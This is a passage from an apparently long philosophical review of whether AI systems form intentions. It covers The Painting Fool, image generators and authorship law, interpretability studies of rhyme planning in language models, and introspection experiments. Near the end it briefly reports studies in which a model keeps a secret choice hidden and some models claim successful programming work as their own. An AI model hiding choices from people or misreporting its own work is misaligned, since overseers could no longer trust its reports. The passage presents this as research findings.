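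The standard proposed by Guckelsberger and colleagues excludes some robots that seem to act for themselves. In the *Curious Whispers* project, simple robots listened for tunes that were neither too familiar nor too strange, and made up their own when they heard nothing interesting. The researchers doubt that these robots owned their goals, because it is unclear how an interesting tune helped a robot survive. They are more hopeful about robots that try to preserve their "empowerment", which is roughly how much a robot's actions can affect what it senses next. A robot losing this influence is probably in danger. But a designer would have to build in the drive for empowerment too, so anyone defending the standard must argue that a goal's origin matters less than whether the system's existence depends on it.

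The proposal plausibly explains how something can matter to a system, but it is less convincing as an account of intention. A bacterium swims towards sugar without settling on anything or planning how to get there. Guckelsberger and colleagues accept that their conditions may not be sufficient, and they leave for later research how a system could get from surviving to painting portraits. People also have many aims that do nothing for their survival. A poet who knows that she has a week to live may spend it finishing a sonnet, and that goal is surely her own. A weaker claim would be that only beings that maintain themselves can have goals of their own, even if some of those goals have nothing to do with survival. The poet's case is compatible with this claim, but the claim needs a separate argument.

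Guckelsberger and colleagues cite Ventura for a much less demanding standard, by which a system is intentional if it has a purpose, goal or directive for its creative action. The Painting Fool was intentional in 2013 by this standard, wherever the chain of questions ends, because a goal that someone else supplied is still a goal. The standard is easy to apply, and it separates a program that aims at bleariness from one that scatters paint at random. But a thermostat also has a directive, so the standard can't settle whether The Painting Fool had intentions in the way Ruth and Ana do.

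Colton still regards motivation as the hard part. In *Twenty-Five Years of The Painting Fool Project*, Colton and Pérez Ferrer (2026) report that after projects like the Paris exhibition, critics complained less about the program's autonomy in *how* it painted, but the question of *why* it painted remained. They think it is still reasonable to say that the creativity comes more from the programmer than from the program. They describe how software could record parts of its daily existence and make art about what it is like to be that software. Its answers to "Why?" would then be about itself, but a programmer would have decided that they should be.

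### No choice but to paint

In *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art*, McCormack, Gifford and Hutchings (2019) raise a different objection, that software written to generate art has no choice but to generate it, whereas a human artist can decide not to make art, or not to be an artist at all. They compare such programs to slaves and conclude that the programs lack intention.

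The Painting Fool turned some visitors away, but this is weak evidence that the intention was its own, because the rule that made it decline was as fixed as the rules that made it paint. On a day of cheerful news, it could not have declined for another reason, such as being tired of painting faces.

Commissioned work provides a better reply, because artists often make what other people tell them to make. Cohen was given the cover of a book that friends were preparing for the poet Jerome Rothenberg's sixtieth birthday, and he spent almost two months teaching AARON about heads so that it could draw a likeness. Cohen intended that likeness even though the cover was someone else's order. The Painting Fool has had commissions too. In 2014, the Japanese company UBIC ordered pictures for its offices and asked for a portrait from a live sitting and a piece involving Alan Turing. A human painter with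 the same brief would have formed many intentions while carrying it out.

McCormack and colleagues could answer that Cohen was free to refuse. But David Drake, an enslaved potter in nineteenth-century South Carolina, had no choice about making jars, and he still plainly intended the couplets he composed and wrote on some of them. So someone can be forced to make things and still have exact intentions about them. McCormack and colleagues also say that software lacks the mental states that might lead it to consider making art in the first place, which Drake obviously had. If that is the real difference, the objection rests on software's lack of a mind, and software's inability to refuse adds little.

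Another reply is that people did not choose their basic motives either. Evolution and upbringing gave them a liking for making things and for being admired. Dennett developed this point with a story about someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect their hibernation capsule for four hundred years. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and make plans that its builder never thought of. If the robot's goals are only derived from its builder's, then our goals are derived too, at least on one view of evolution, in which people are machines that genes built to preserve themselves.

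Evolution doesn't intend anything, so when Ana intends to make a vase, the intention can only be hers. The robot, however, has a builder with intentions, which is why it is natural to treat The Painting Fool's general purpose as Colton's. But Colton didn't intend to make one particular visitor's portrait bleary, so that aim belonged either to the program or to nobody. "Nobody" seems the better answer, because the program could neither reconsider the aim nor plan freely around it.

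### Pictures made from prompts

The user of an image generator supplies the aim, as when Ana asks for a red vase on a table. The engineers who built the generator intend its pictures to fit people's prompts, but they have no intentions about Ana's vase, just as a camera's makers have none about a particular photograph.

Ana can intend more of the picture as she goes. If she looks at the first result and asks for a narrower neck, she intends that neck in the next one. If she generates forty pictures and keeps the best, approving its details afterward doesn't mean she intended them, as with Nietzsche's rereading of *Zarathustra*.

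According to *Growing the Image* (Young and Terrone 2024), the philosopher of art Claire Anscomb (not Elizabeth Anscombe) thinks that AI systems are not artists, because they don't seem able to form intentions to make art. But they can work through many steps without human help and produce features of a picture non-accidentally. In her view, they therefore contribute to the work, and whether they deserve some credit for it depends on what kinds of artistic value we recognise.

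Young and Terrone reply with an example in which one person pours a glass of wine while another photographs the splashes. Neither controls the exact ripples, so the wine is in a sense autonomous, but nobody would credit it for the photographs. Anscomb can reasonably answer that the wine does not respond to what the photographer wants, while the generator produces a vase because Ana asked for one.

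A garden is a better comparison, and Young and Terrone prefer it. It is no accident when someone who plants sunflower seeds gets sunflowers. She can prune and water them, wait, and try again, but she can't decide the shape of each petal. Young and Terrone conclude that the image generator Midjourney is an artistic medium that does a good deal by itself, like a garden, rather than an agent or a tool. They argue that a tool that behaves unpredictably is usually broken, whereas Midjourney is meant to produce pictures that its users can't foresee. They think users have only weak control over the result, but enough to express themselves through it.

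Their contrast with painting partly reflects when they wrote. They say that a user can't ask for a sunflower that takes up exactly one third of the canvas, but users can now give some generators a sketch to follow, or mark one area of a picture and have only that area redone. The more a user does this, the more of the picture she intends. The comparison with gardening still explains the details she leaves open. A generator can produce the neck of a vase non-accidentally, as a seed produces a petal, without anyone intending its shape. Anscomb could accept this and still say that the generator contributed to the picture, since she doesn't claim that it intended anything.

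American law also considers what a person had in mind, and patents require a more complete idea than copyright does. An inventor must have formed a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The federal appeals court for patents held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human being can be an inventor, and the Patent Office's guidance of November 2025 treats AI systems as tools that a human inventor may use. In copyright, the Supreme Court protected a photograph of Oscar Wilde in 1884 because it came from the photographer's own mental conception. Authors need not foresee every detail, however. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), an appeals court said that a copyist who makes an unintended change, perhaps because a clap of thunder startled him, may adopt it as his own. The appeals court in Washington held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that the author must be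 human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't give users enough control over a picture to count as its authors, although they can claim what they add or arrange themselves. A user who picks one picture out of forty adopts something unplanned, as the startled copyist does, but the copyist made the marks by hand.

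## A rhyming couplet: whether a language model plans a particular word

The Painting Fool's programmers wrote its aim into its code. If a language model has an aim, such as ending a line on a certain word, it is somewhere in the numbers that training produced, and researchers have to find it and show what it does.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their company, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line, generated by picking the most probable token at each step, was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

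The second line had to make sense and also rhyme with "grab it". The model might have improvised, writing sensible words until it neared the end and only then finding a rhyme. Or it might have chosen a rhyme in advance and written the line to lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues expected it to improvise.

### "Rabbit" at the line break

A model's internal activity is hard to read because most of the model's units take part in many unrelated calculations. Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute, made up of 30 million "features", for part of the model. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. The researchers traced which features contributed to which others, and used this to propose an account of how the model arrived at "rabbit".

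On their account, the "it" at the end of the opening line activated features for words that rhyme with it. At the line break, which is a token like any other, those rhyme features activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then contributed to the word "like", through features that are usually active just before comparisons. They also contributed to "rabbit" itself at the end of the line.

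The substitute copies the model imperfectly, so this was only a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the activity of the model itself:

- **Suppressing "rabbit".** The model turned to "habit", and the words in between changed to suit it. One such line was "His hunger was a powerful habit".
- **Inserting another word.** When they suppressed both candidates and inserted "green", the model restructured the line so that it could end in "green".
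- **Trying other places.** The same change at any token other than the line break had no effect on the last word.

They then inserted "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", for example, inserting "green" produced "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green."

The words changed to fit the state at the line break, as would be expected if that state worked like a goal rather than a forecast. The goal is also quite specific, though perhaps not down to a single word. One of the lines that Lindsey and colleagues list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the features may partly encode the animal.

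But "green" doesn't rhyme with "delight". If Ruth had found herself heading for "green" in a couplet that was supposed to rhyme, she would have crossed the line out. The model wrote its way to the inserted word quite smoothly and lost the rhyme, which was the reason for having a word in mind at all. (In the other 30% of cases, the demand for a rhyme may have won, or the inserted pattern may simply have been too weak.)

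The experiment shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes writes towards a planned word, but not how often it does so without interference. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, Claude may have been improvising, or their substitute model may have lacked features for the words Claude was planning. They say their tracing method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are successes.

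### A model that improvised

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the contrast between planning and improvising into a test that researchers can apply to other models. By their criteria, a model is planning for a later word if one of its features meets two conditions. First, the feature must encode that word, meaning it pushes the output towards the word. Second, suppressing the feature early on must change the next word, change at least one of the words in between, and remove the later word from the text. If the feature encodes the word but has an effect only immediately before the model writes it, the model is improvising. They leave a case undecided if the later word already appears in the prompt or if suppressing the feature produces nonsense.

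The researchers gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. It completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which is arguably as good as Claude's line, but no group of features met both conditions. Some features responded to sounds such as "et" and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab", and together they seem to have favoured "habit" only at the last moment. So a model can produce a sensible rhyme without planning it, and a reader couldn't tell from the two couplets which model had planned.

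The same model did plan in some of the programming tasks that Nainani and colleagues gave it. In one task, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python numbers 1. When the model wrote a comma after the list's name, leaving room for an instruction to sort by item 1, a feature for "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. In other tasks the model improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next. Whether the model plans may therefore be too general a question.

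### Why a readable rhyme is not yet a plan

Other researchers have looked for plans using probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activity. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use probes to predict features of a model's whole response, rather than a single line, before the model has written anything. One such feature is which character it will choose for a story. They call this "emergent response planning", and report that the probes reveal more about the coming answers than the models can state themselves.

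Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that being able to predict a model's output from its activity with a probe is not evidence that the model planned it. A program that can only count 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on needs no plan, yet a probe could predict its output many steps ahead. Similarly, if someone asks for a story about an animal in the Arctic, a probe might predict a polar bear because the prompt makes one likely. Even if the activity encodes a polar bear, the model may never use that information. Hanna and Ameisen therefore count something as a plan only if it causes the model to write the later word, which they call forward planning, and to write earlier words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning.

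Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* how much what a model encodes can differ from what it uses. They tested 14 models with public weights from Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3 families. They had each model complete couplets, and trained probes on 1,000 of them to predict the rhyme word from the model's activity at the line break, about eight tokens earlier on average. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, but in couplets they did far better. The signal was strongest in the largest models of each family.

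Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. They ran a model on the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and again with "fear" in place of "fright". They copied the activity at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, and checked whether the new second line rhymed with "fear". They did this with five pairs of lines and 20 completions of each.

Copying the activity at the last word of the opening line usually changed the rhyme, except in the smallest models. Copying it at the line break changed the rhyme in 67% of completions for Gemma-3-27B, but in no more than 7% for any of the other 13 models, including Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large. So in most of the models, the activity at the line break contains information about the coming rhyme that has almost no effect on what they write.

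In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moves from the last word to the line break about halfway through the model's 62 layers. Ma and Rui traced most of it to five attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. Changing only what these five heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with 63% when they replaced all the activity at the line break in the best layer. They acknowledge that the state at the line break might influence the line only when someone inserts it artificially, and that five pairs of lines is a small sample.

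### How far ahead the models write

Suppose a model doesn't use the line break and instead goes back to the last word of the first line whenever it needs the rhyme. Changing the activity at that word will change the rhyme whether the model plans the rhyme or improvises it. If the activity at "fright" is replaced with the activity for "fear", the model is in effect completing a different poem. To find out whether it plans, researchers have to look at the words between "fright" and the rhyme.

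Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, did this for 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used 1,050 opening lines from ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". To steer a model from rhymes for "sick" to rhymes for "pain", they computed

steering pattern = 1.5 × (average activity for "pain" lines − average activity for "sick" lines)

and added the result to the model's activity at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the opening line changed the rhyme in every model, nearly always about as reliably as the model rhymed without steering. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B, so the two studies agree about the line break.

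The steered lines also differed before the last word. Gemma2 9B completed one couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To measure this effect, they removed the opening line and the last word of the second line, then had the model supply a new last word. For example, the model might be given "And stood for years, enduring every", which originally ended in "trick". In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict, even though the prompt no longer contained a line to rhyme with. The earlier words in the second line must have made that rhyme more likely. Maar and colleagues conclude that such planning is universal, and that even models with a billion parameters do it.

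Hanna and Ameisen reached a more sceptical conclusion about Qwen-3, one of the families that Maar and colleagues tested. They began with a task that requires planning only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" when it should. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, so the model's choice of article depended on a noun it had not yet written.

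Couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme. It seemed to write most of the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active, and the model then used the rhyming sound from the end of the opening line.

When Hanna and Ameisen replaced that sound with another, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. They then took second lines that a model had written with and without this steering, removed the last word of each, and had the model complete them while still steering towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so steering had not made the earlier words in the line a noticeably better setup for that rhyme.

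They did find a few signs of planning over short phrases. A feature for "night", for example, might become active just before the model wrote "in the night". Such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

### Whether the studies conflict

The studies use the word "planning" for somewhat different things:

| Study | What counted as planning | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | A state at the line break changes the last word and the words before it | Found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in about half of the poems |
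| Nainani and colleagues | A feature for a particular later word changes both that word and the words before it | Not found in Gemma-2-2B |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering changes the rhyme, and the words before it favour that rhyme | Found in all 23 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Steering changes the rhyme, and the new words lead to it better than the old ones would | Only the change of rhyme found clearly, in larger Qwen-3 models |
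| Ma and Rui | Replacing the activity at the line break changes the rhyme | Found only in Gemma-3-27B |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from these differences. If the rhyme of the opening line's last word affects the words a model writes next, the model can pass Maar and colleagues' test and still fail Ma and Rui's. The states also differ in content. A state that encodes "-ight" favours "light", "night" and dozens of other words, so it is more like Ruth's decision that her couplet should rhyme than her decision to end on "key".

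The disagreement over Qwen-3 is harder to explain, because both teams tested whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it. Their tests probably differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues removed every other reason to rhyme, so even a slight tendency for the remaining words to prepare for the rhyme could show. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, and the steering may have been strong enough to hide a slight tendency. Short-range planning would also fit both results. A line that ends "the day and the" strongly favours "night", even if the model started planning for "night" only three words earlier. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads carrying the rhyme usually had an effect only towards the end of the line.

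The clearest evidence that a model can aim at one word throughout a line therefore still comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its weights are not public, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment on it, and attempts to reproduce the result in other models need care. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) inserted "around" at each token of a poem in turn, using the small model Gemma 2 2B. At one token, the last in the prompt, where the missing rhyme was due, the probability of "around" jumped from about 5 in 100 million to 46%. In a correction of July 2026, Jacopin reports that the line break itself has no causal effect in the small models he tested. His result shows where Gemma 2 2B picks its next word, which every language model has to do. Although the jump resembles the sharp effect in Claude, it doesn't show that Gemma 2 2B prepared for the word in advance.

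Planning generally increased with model size in the studies that compared models of different sizes, but size alone isn't enough, as Llama-3.1-70B shows. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the experiments don't settle how the strongest current models write verse.

### States that stand for a task

Williams, whose five marks of intention appeared earlier, compares them with two kinds of state inside language models, the "rabbit" features and function vectors. Function vectors represent a task to perform rather than a word to produce.

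If someone gives a language model the pairs "rich, poor", "young, old" and "big, small", followed by "up", it will probably answer "down", because it has picked up the task from the examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Eric Todd and colleagues found compact patterns of activity that carry such tasks, including one for giving opposites and another for translating English words into Spanish. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Williams gives the example of a model that receives only the word "common" and produces "rare" when researchers insert the pattern for opposites. The patterns work in contexts quite unlike the ones they came from, and to some extent researchers can add them together to make the model perform a more complex task.

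Function vectors are relevant to the view that people intend actions and not states of affairs. The "rabbit" features seem to represent part of a finished line, whereas the function vector for opposites is closer to representing *giving the opposite*. But it may not represent this very abstractly. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that the function vectors for a single concept are almost unrelated if one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions, whereas a person who intends to give the opposite of a word has the same intention in both formats. The models do contain more stable representations of the concept, but these come from largely different attention heads. The paper concludes that the components that encode a concept most abstractly are not the ones that drive performance.

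### The five marks applied

Both kinds of state seem to have a *directive function*, because inserting them makes the model produce the matching output. Ward (2026) suggests a further reason to treat such states as representations: they help explain how a system reaches a particular outcome under varying conditions. The "rabbit" features do this fairly well, since inserting them into different poems led the model by different routes to "the path of a lone white rabbit" and to a chatbot "who loved to chat like a rabbit".

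Williams notes that, according to some philosophers, a thing's function depends on its history. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors to survive. A model that is learning to predict existing text writes nothing of its own, so a state for "rabbit" would have been useful for guessing how somebody else's line ended. The state's ability to steer the model's own writing might then be a side effect rather than its function. Williams adds that this worry is weaker for models trained further on text they produced themselves, because that training can favour a state because of what it causes the model to write.

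Some of the experiments fit this suggestion. Maar and colleagues found more planning in models further trained to follow instructions, and Nainani and colleagues found that such training improved plans that were already present. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model learning from existing text has little need to plan, since the text supplies the right next word even when the model has failed to prepare for it. They expect more pressure to plan when a model has to continue from words it generated itself.

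Williams's other complication is that a model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. If a "rabbit" state becomes active while the model is still reading a poem that the user supplied, the state can't be directing the model's writing at that point and is more like an expectation. The same state might be something like a goal when the model is writing.

Williams thinks the case for *reach in time* and *abstraction* is fairly strong, though it is unclear how far either extends. "Rabbit" was active for the length of a line, while some plans have to last through hours of work. The contents range from a particular word to a whole type of task, with the rhyme families in the later studies in between.

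The evidence for a *role in planning* comes mainly from the couplet, because the research on function vectors did not examine how one such state leads to another. In Claude, a state for rhyming with "it" activated candidate words that rhyme, including "rabbit", which in turn activated the kind of phrase that could lead up to it. This resembles the step from an end to its means in Williams's holiday example.

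Williams finds the least resemblance in *commitment*. At the line break, "rabbit" and "habit" were both active, and both influenced the words that followed. If the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the same prompt might produce "rabbit" seven times out of ten and "habit" the other three. An intention would have ruled one of them out. The model seems only to have had a stronger tendency to produce one word than the other, and Williams suspects this is typical of systems that always have many features active at once.

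At the line break, the model seems to be in much the same position as Bratman's video-game player with his two targets, but the comparison becomes less apt as the line goes on. Each word the model writes depends on the words before it, and after "His hunger was like a starving", "habit" would make no sense and "rabbit" is almost the only candidate left. People also commit themselves partly by what they do, as Ruth did when she changed her opening line to rhyme with "key". But she had settled on "key" before she changed the line, and the experiment doesn't show that the model had settled on "rabbit" before it wrote "like".

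Inserting "green" after the line break did not change how Claude's line ended. The rest of the calculation may take the planned word only from the line break, so that a change anywhere else has no effect. That would explain the result without the stability that commitment also requires. Jacopin describes the small models he studied as committing early and irrevocably, because none of their later layers corrects the choice even when it is wrong. Bratman's kind of stability is different, since he allows people to change their minds for a good reason. A better test would be to give the model such a reason halfway through the line, for instance by telling it that the poem must not mention animals, and see whether it drops "rabbit" and finds another ending.

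Williams's verdict is therefore mixed, and he thinks these states may be borderline cases. Friedman and Duede, who doubt that researchers can match internal patterns to intentions at all, could point out how much the findings depend on the method. Jacopin, for example, tried six standard methods of redirecting rhymes in Gemma 2 2B, and all six failed before a feature-based method succeeded. The experiments are less fragile when they change a model's activity and measure what it then writes, because the results are also evidence about behaviour.

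### Representing a poem before writing it

Pearson and colleagues assumed that AI systems cannot represent their output, even approximately, before producing it. This now looks false as a claim about all generative models. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the last word of a line before writing any of the line, and used that representation to write the rest. Gemma-3-27B represented at least the rhyme at the line break, and used it. The experiments were on language models, so they don't show whether image generators represent a picture before producing it.

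Roughly representing what is to come is only part of intending it. *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, by Williams and co-authors, distinguishes three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for authorship, according to its abstract on PhilPeople. It argues that all three may arise in at least some generative models, and concludes that a lack of intentions is unlikely to be what prevents these models from being authors, if anything does. The couplet experiments only partly support this, because they provide little evidence of commitment.

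Anscomb, the philosopher of art, argues that AI systems can't direct know-how and an ability to evaluate towards a task because they lack intentions. The "rabbit" features make it harder to deny that a model can direct what it knows about rhyme and grammar towards a particular ending. The lines that end in "green" support her view, since the model finished them without restoring the rhyme. But unlike Ruth with her drafts, the model had no opportunity to revise them.

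## A word the model did not choose: whether a model can tell what it meant to say

If Ruth's brother printed her couplet with "keg" in place of "key", she would know that she hadn't meant to write "keg". She might show him her notebook to prove it, but she wouldn't need to check it herself. A language model can always read the words it has apparently written, but it is harder to establish whether it can also tell what it was going to write.

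Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. (Lindsey was also the first author of the couplet study.)

### Putting a word in Claude's mouth

Developers can write the beginning of a model's answer themselves, which they call prefilling. Lindsey showed models a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. He prefilled the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

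Lindsey then tampered with the model's earlier activity. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activity just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He added this pattern while the model was processing the sentence about the painting, before "bread" appeared as its answer. Although the text of the conversation had not changed, the model now more often said it had meant the word, and it made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind.

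Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and compared three conditions:

- He inserted nothing.
- He inserted the pattern for the word in the answer.
- He inserted the pattern for some other random word, to check that the disturbance alone was not responsible.

He also tried inserting the matching pattern only after the answer, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant to say "bread". This did not have a similar effect, so "bread" had to be active before the answer for the model to accept the word as intended.

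In Claude Opus 4.1, the matching pattern significantly reduced how often the model called the word an accident, but only when inserted in a band of layers around the middle. Lindsey found the largest reductions in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models he tested, and smaller ones in many others. He compared the models using each one's best result across many layers and five strengths of insertion. With only 50 pairs, the best of so many settings would probably show some reduction by chance, so the small effects are weak evidence.

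The scoring was also generous. In the "bread" example, Claude said it had meant the word, then backed away from its bizarre explanation, and Lindsey did not count this as calling the word an accident. Neither of the answers he offered was quite right. Lindsey wrote "bread", so it was not Claude's action, just as spilling coffee is not a man's action when someone else jiggles his hand. A model that apologises for the word is right that it didn't intend it but wrong to accept that it said it.

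Lindsey also cautions that he used very few wordings of the prompts, that models never encounter such insertions in training, and that a pattern may have meanings for a model beyond the word he named it after. He calls the models' access to their internal states highly unreliable, and thinks they more likely rely on several narrow mechanisms than on a general ability to observe themselves.

### A record or a recomputation

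Suppose Ana has forgotten which glaze she planned to use on a jar. She could check her notebook, or look at the jar and work out which glaze she would have chosen. Both methods might give the right answer, but only the notebook's answer depends on what she decided. Similarly, a model asked about "bread" could check a record of what it had been about to say, or infer what it would have said.

Lindsey's results favour the view that the model consults a record of its planned answer. A model that recomputed its answer from the words alone would have given the same verdict with or without the insertion, because the words were the same. But a model produces each new token using stored results of its calculations for earlier tokens, and Lindsey changed those results. He may have changed the model's understanding of the sentence rather than a record of its planned answer, in which case a model that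 recomputed its answer might also have judged "bread" a natural response. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, but copying may not require much understanding. He accepts that there is a spectrum between the two explanations.

The closest follow-up has the same difficulty. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B open requests, such as thinking of a food and explaining why it is interesting, and specific ones, such as describing haggis. The model had to answer and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. When the researchers began its answer to the open request with "Haggis is", it reported the prefill. They then replaced its stored activity for the open request with its activity for the haggis request. Across five subjects, including food and sport, this swap lowered the probability that the model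 reported a prefill from between 56% and 99% to below 1% in four subjects and 16% in the fifth.

The swap also worked in reverse. When the model had chosen its own topic, giving it the stored activity for a different, specific request could make it report a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight subjects the researchers tried, though not at every point when they made the swap. Making the swap after the answer was finished also worked, so the model seems to compare the answer with the stored activity only when it has to judge whether the answer was prefilled.

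This shows that the verdict depends on stored activity as well as on the visible text. But the researchers replaced the stored activity across the whole request. "Haggis is" is an obvious way to begin answering a request to describe haggis, so a model that recomputed its answer from the stored request would also have changed its verdict. A sharper test would alter only the state that selects the word or topic and leave the model's understanding of the request unchanged.

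Sometimes a model has no record of an intention to consult. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which researchers told a model to choose secretly among ten numbered options. A person would normally pick one, but the model's later answers were spread across all ten, and nothing in its state singled out a choice for that run. When the researchers wrote a particular choice into the model's context and labelled it secret, the model assigned that choice a probability of about 99.9%. The model could therefore keep a hidden choice it was given, but it had not made one when told to. Once it had stated a choice, it kept to it about 99% of the time.

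When a model reports an earlier choice, it may be making that choice for the first time. Lindsey's experiment makes it likely that some models draw on earlier internal activity for such reports, but not that this activity always contains a decision.

### Clues that anyone could read

Models also use evidence available to an outsider. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between things like indie and blockbuster games, and inserted text that favoured the option they usually rejected. When asked whether any of the text was inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged untouched text. With the most helpful prompt, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

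A model's success at detecting inserted text depended partly on style. Anthropic's models detected many more insertions when another model had rephrased the text. In records of programming work, some models were more likely to claim the successful attempts as their own. Claude Opus 4.5 also mentioned hidden formatting tags that software had left in the text, and removing the tags changed how often it disowned the messages. A model that relies on such clues is working from observation, like Anscombe's detective.

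Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifteen models choose the better of two responses and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. But when the models gave only their choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also accepted it significantly more often, while six still rejected it almost every time. Some models had apparently been relying on their written reasons to recognize which response they had chosen.

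### Attempts to repeat the insertions

Much of the follow-up work concerns another of Lindsey's tests, in which he told a model that he might insert a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 noticed the insertion and named the concept about 20% of the time. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials.

Results on other models vary. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) attributes a small Llama model's apparent success at yes-or-no detection entirely to a general push towards "yes". *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that this much larger model had no success by Lindsey's strict criteria. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that large open models can detect that something is unusual but often guess wrongly what it is.

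The most detailed criticism, *Introspection or entropy*, covers 14 open models. Inserting a concept also moved them towards "yes" on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?", and more generally made confident answers less confident. A researcher on *Latent Introspection* (2026) replied that the insertion had still been active while the models answered. In that study, the insertion was switched off first, and the model detected 39.9% of insertions with 0.8% false alarms. This required a prompt that explained how detection might work. Without any explanation, the insertions had almost no effect.

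These criticisms apply less to the "bread" experiment. Lindsey inserted the pattern only on the sentence, so it was not active while the model answered. If a general disturbance had made the model less sure that the word was an accident, the pattern for a random word should have worked as well as the pattern for the matching one. For each model, he measured the reduction against the lower of two rates, the rate with no insertion and the rate with a random word.

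### People who defend choices they did not make

Claude's invented explanations resemble something psychologists have found in people. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

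Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% including swaps they reported later. They explained the choices they hadn't made with as much confidence and detail as their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Others revealed their original choice, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn. The researchers called this choice blindness. Wu found a similar effect with written responses: 50 people noticed only 9% of 200 swaps.

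The participants may have noticed more swaps than they reported. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computerised versions of the experiment with 64 people in all. With colour photographs, participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time, and afterwards correctly picked out 83% of those they hadn't reported. Their pupils also widened at swaps they didn't mention. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others thought the swaps were part of the experiment. But with black-and-white faces, they later identified only 29% of the unreported swaps. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to experiments that use card tricks. People probably miss some swaps and notice others without saying so.

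The comparison with Claude is imperfect. In the human experiments, researchers left the participants' original choices alone and changed only the outcome, which participants often accepted. Claude usually rejected the changed outcome until Lindsey changed its earlier activity too. But "bread" is a strange response to a sentence about a painting, while either face was a reasonable choice. Wu found that models too were more likely to accept a false report of their choice when their preference had been weak.

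### Knowledge without observation

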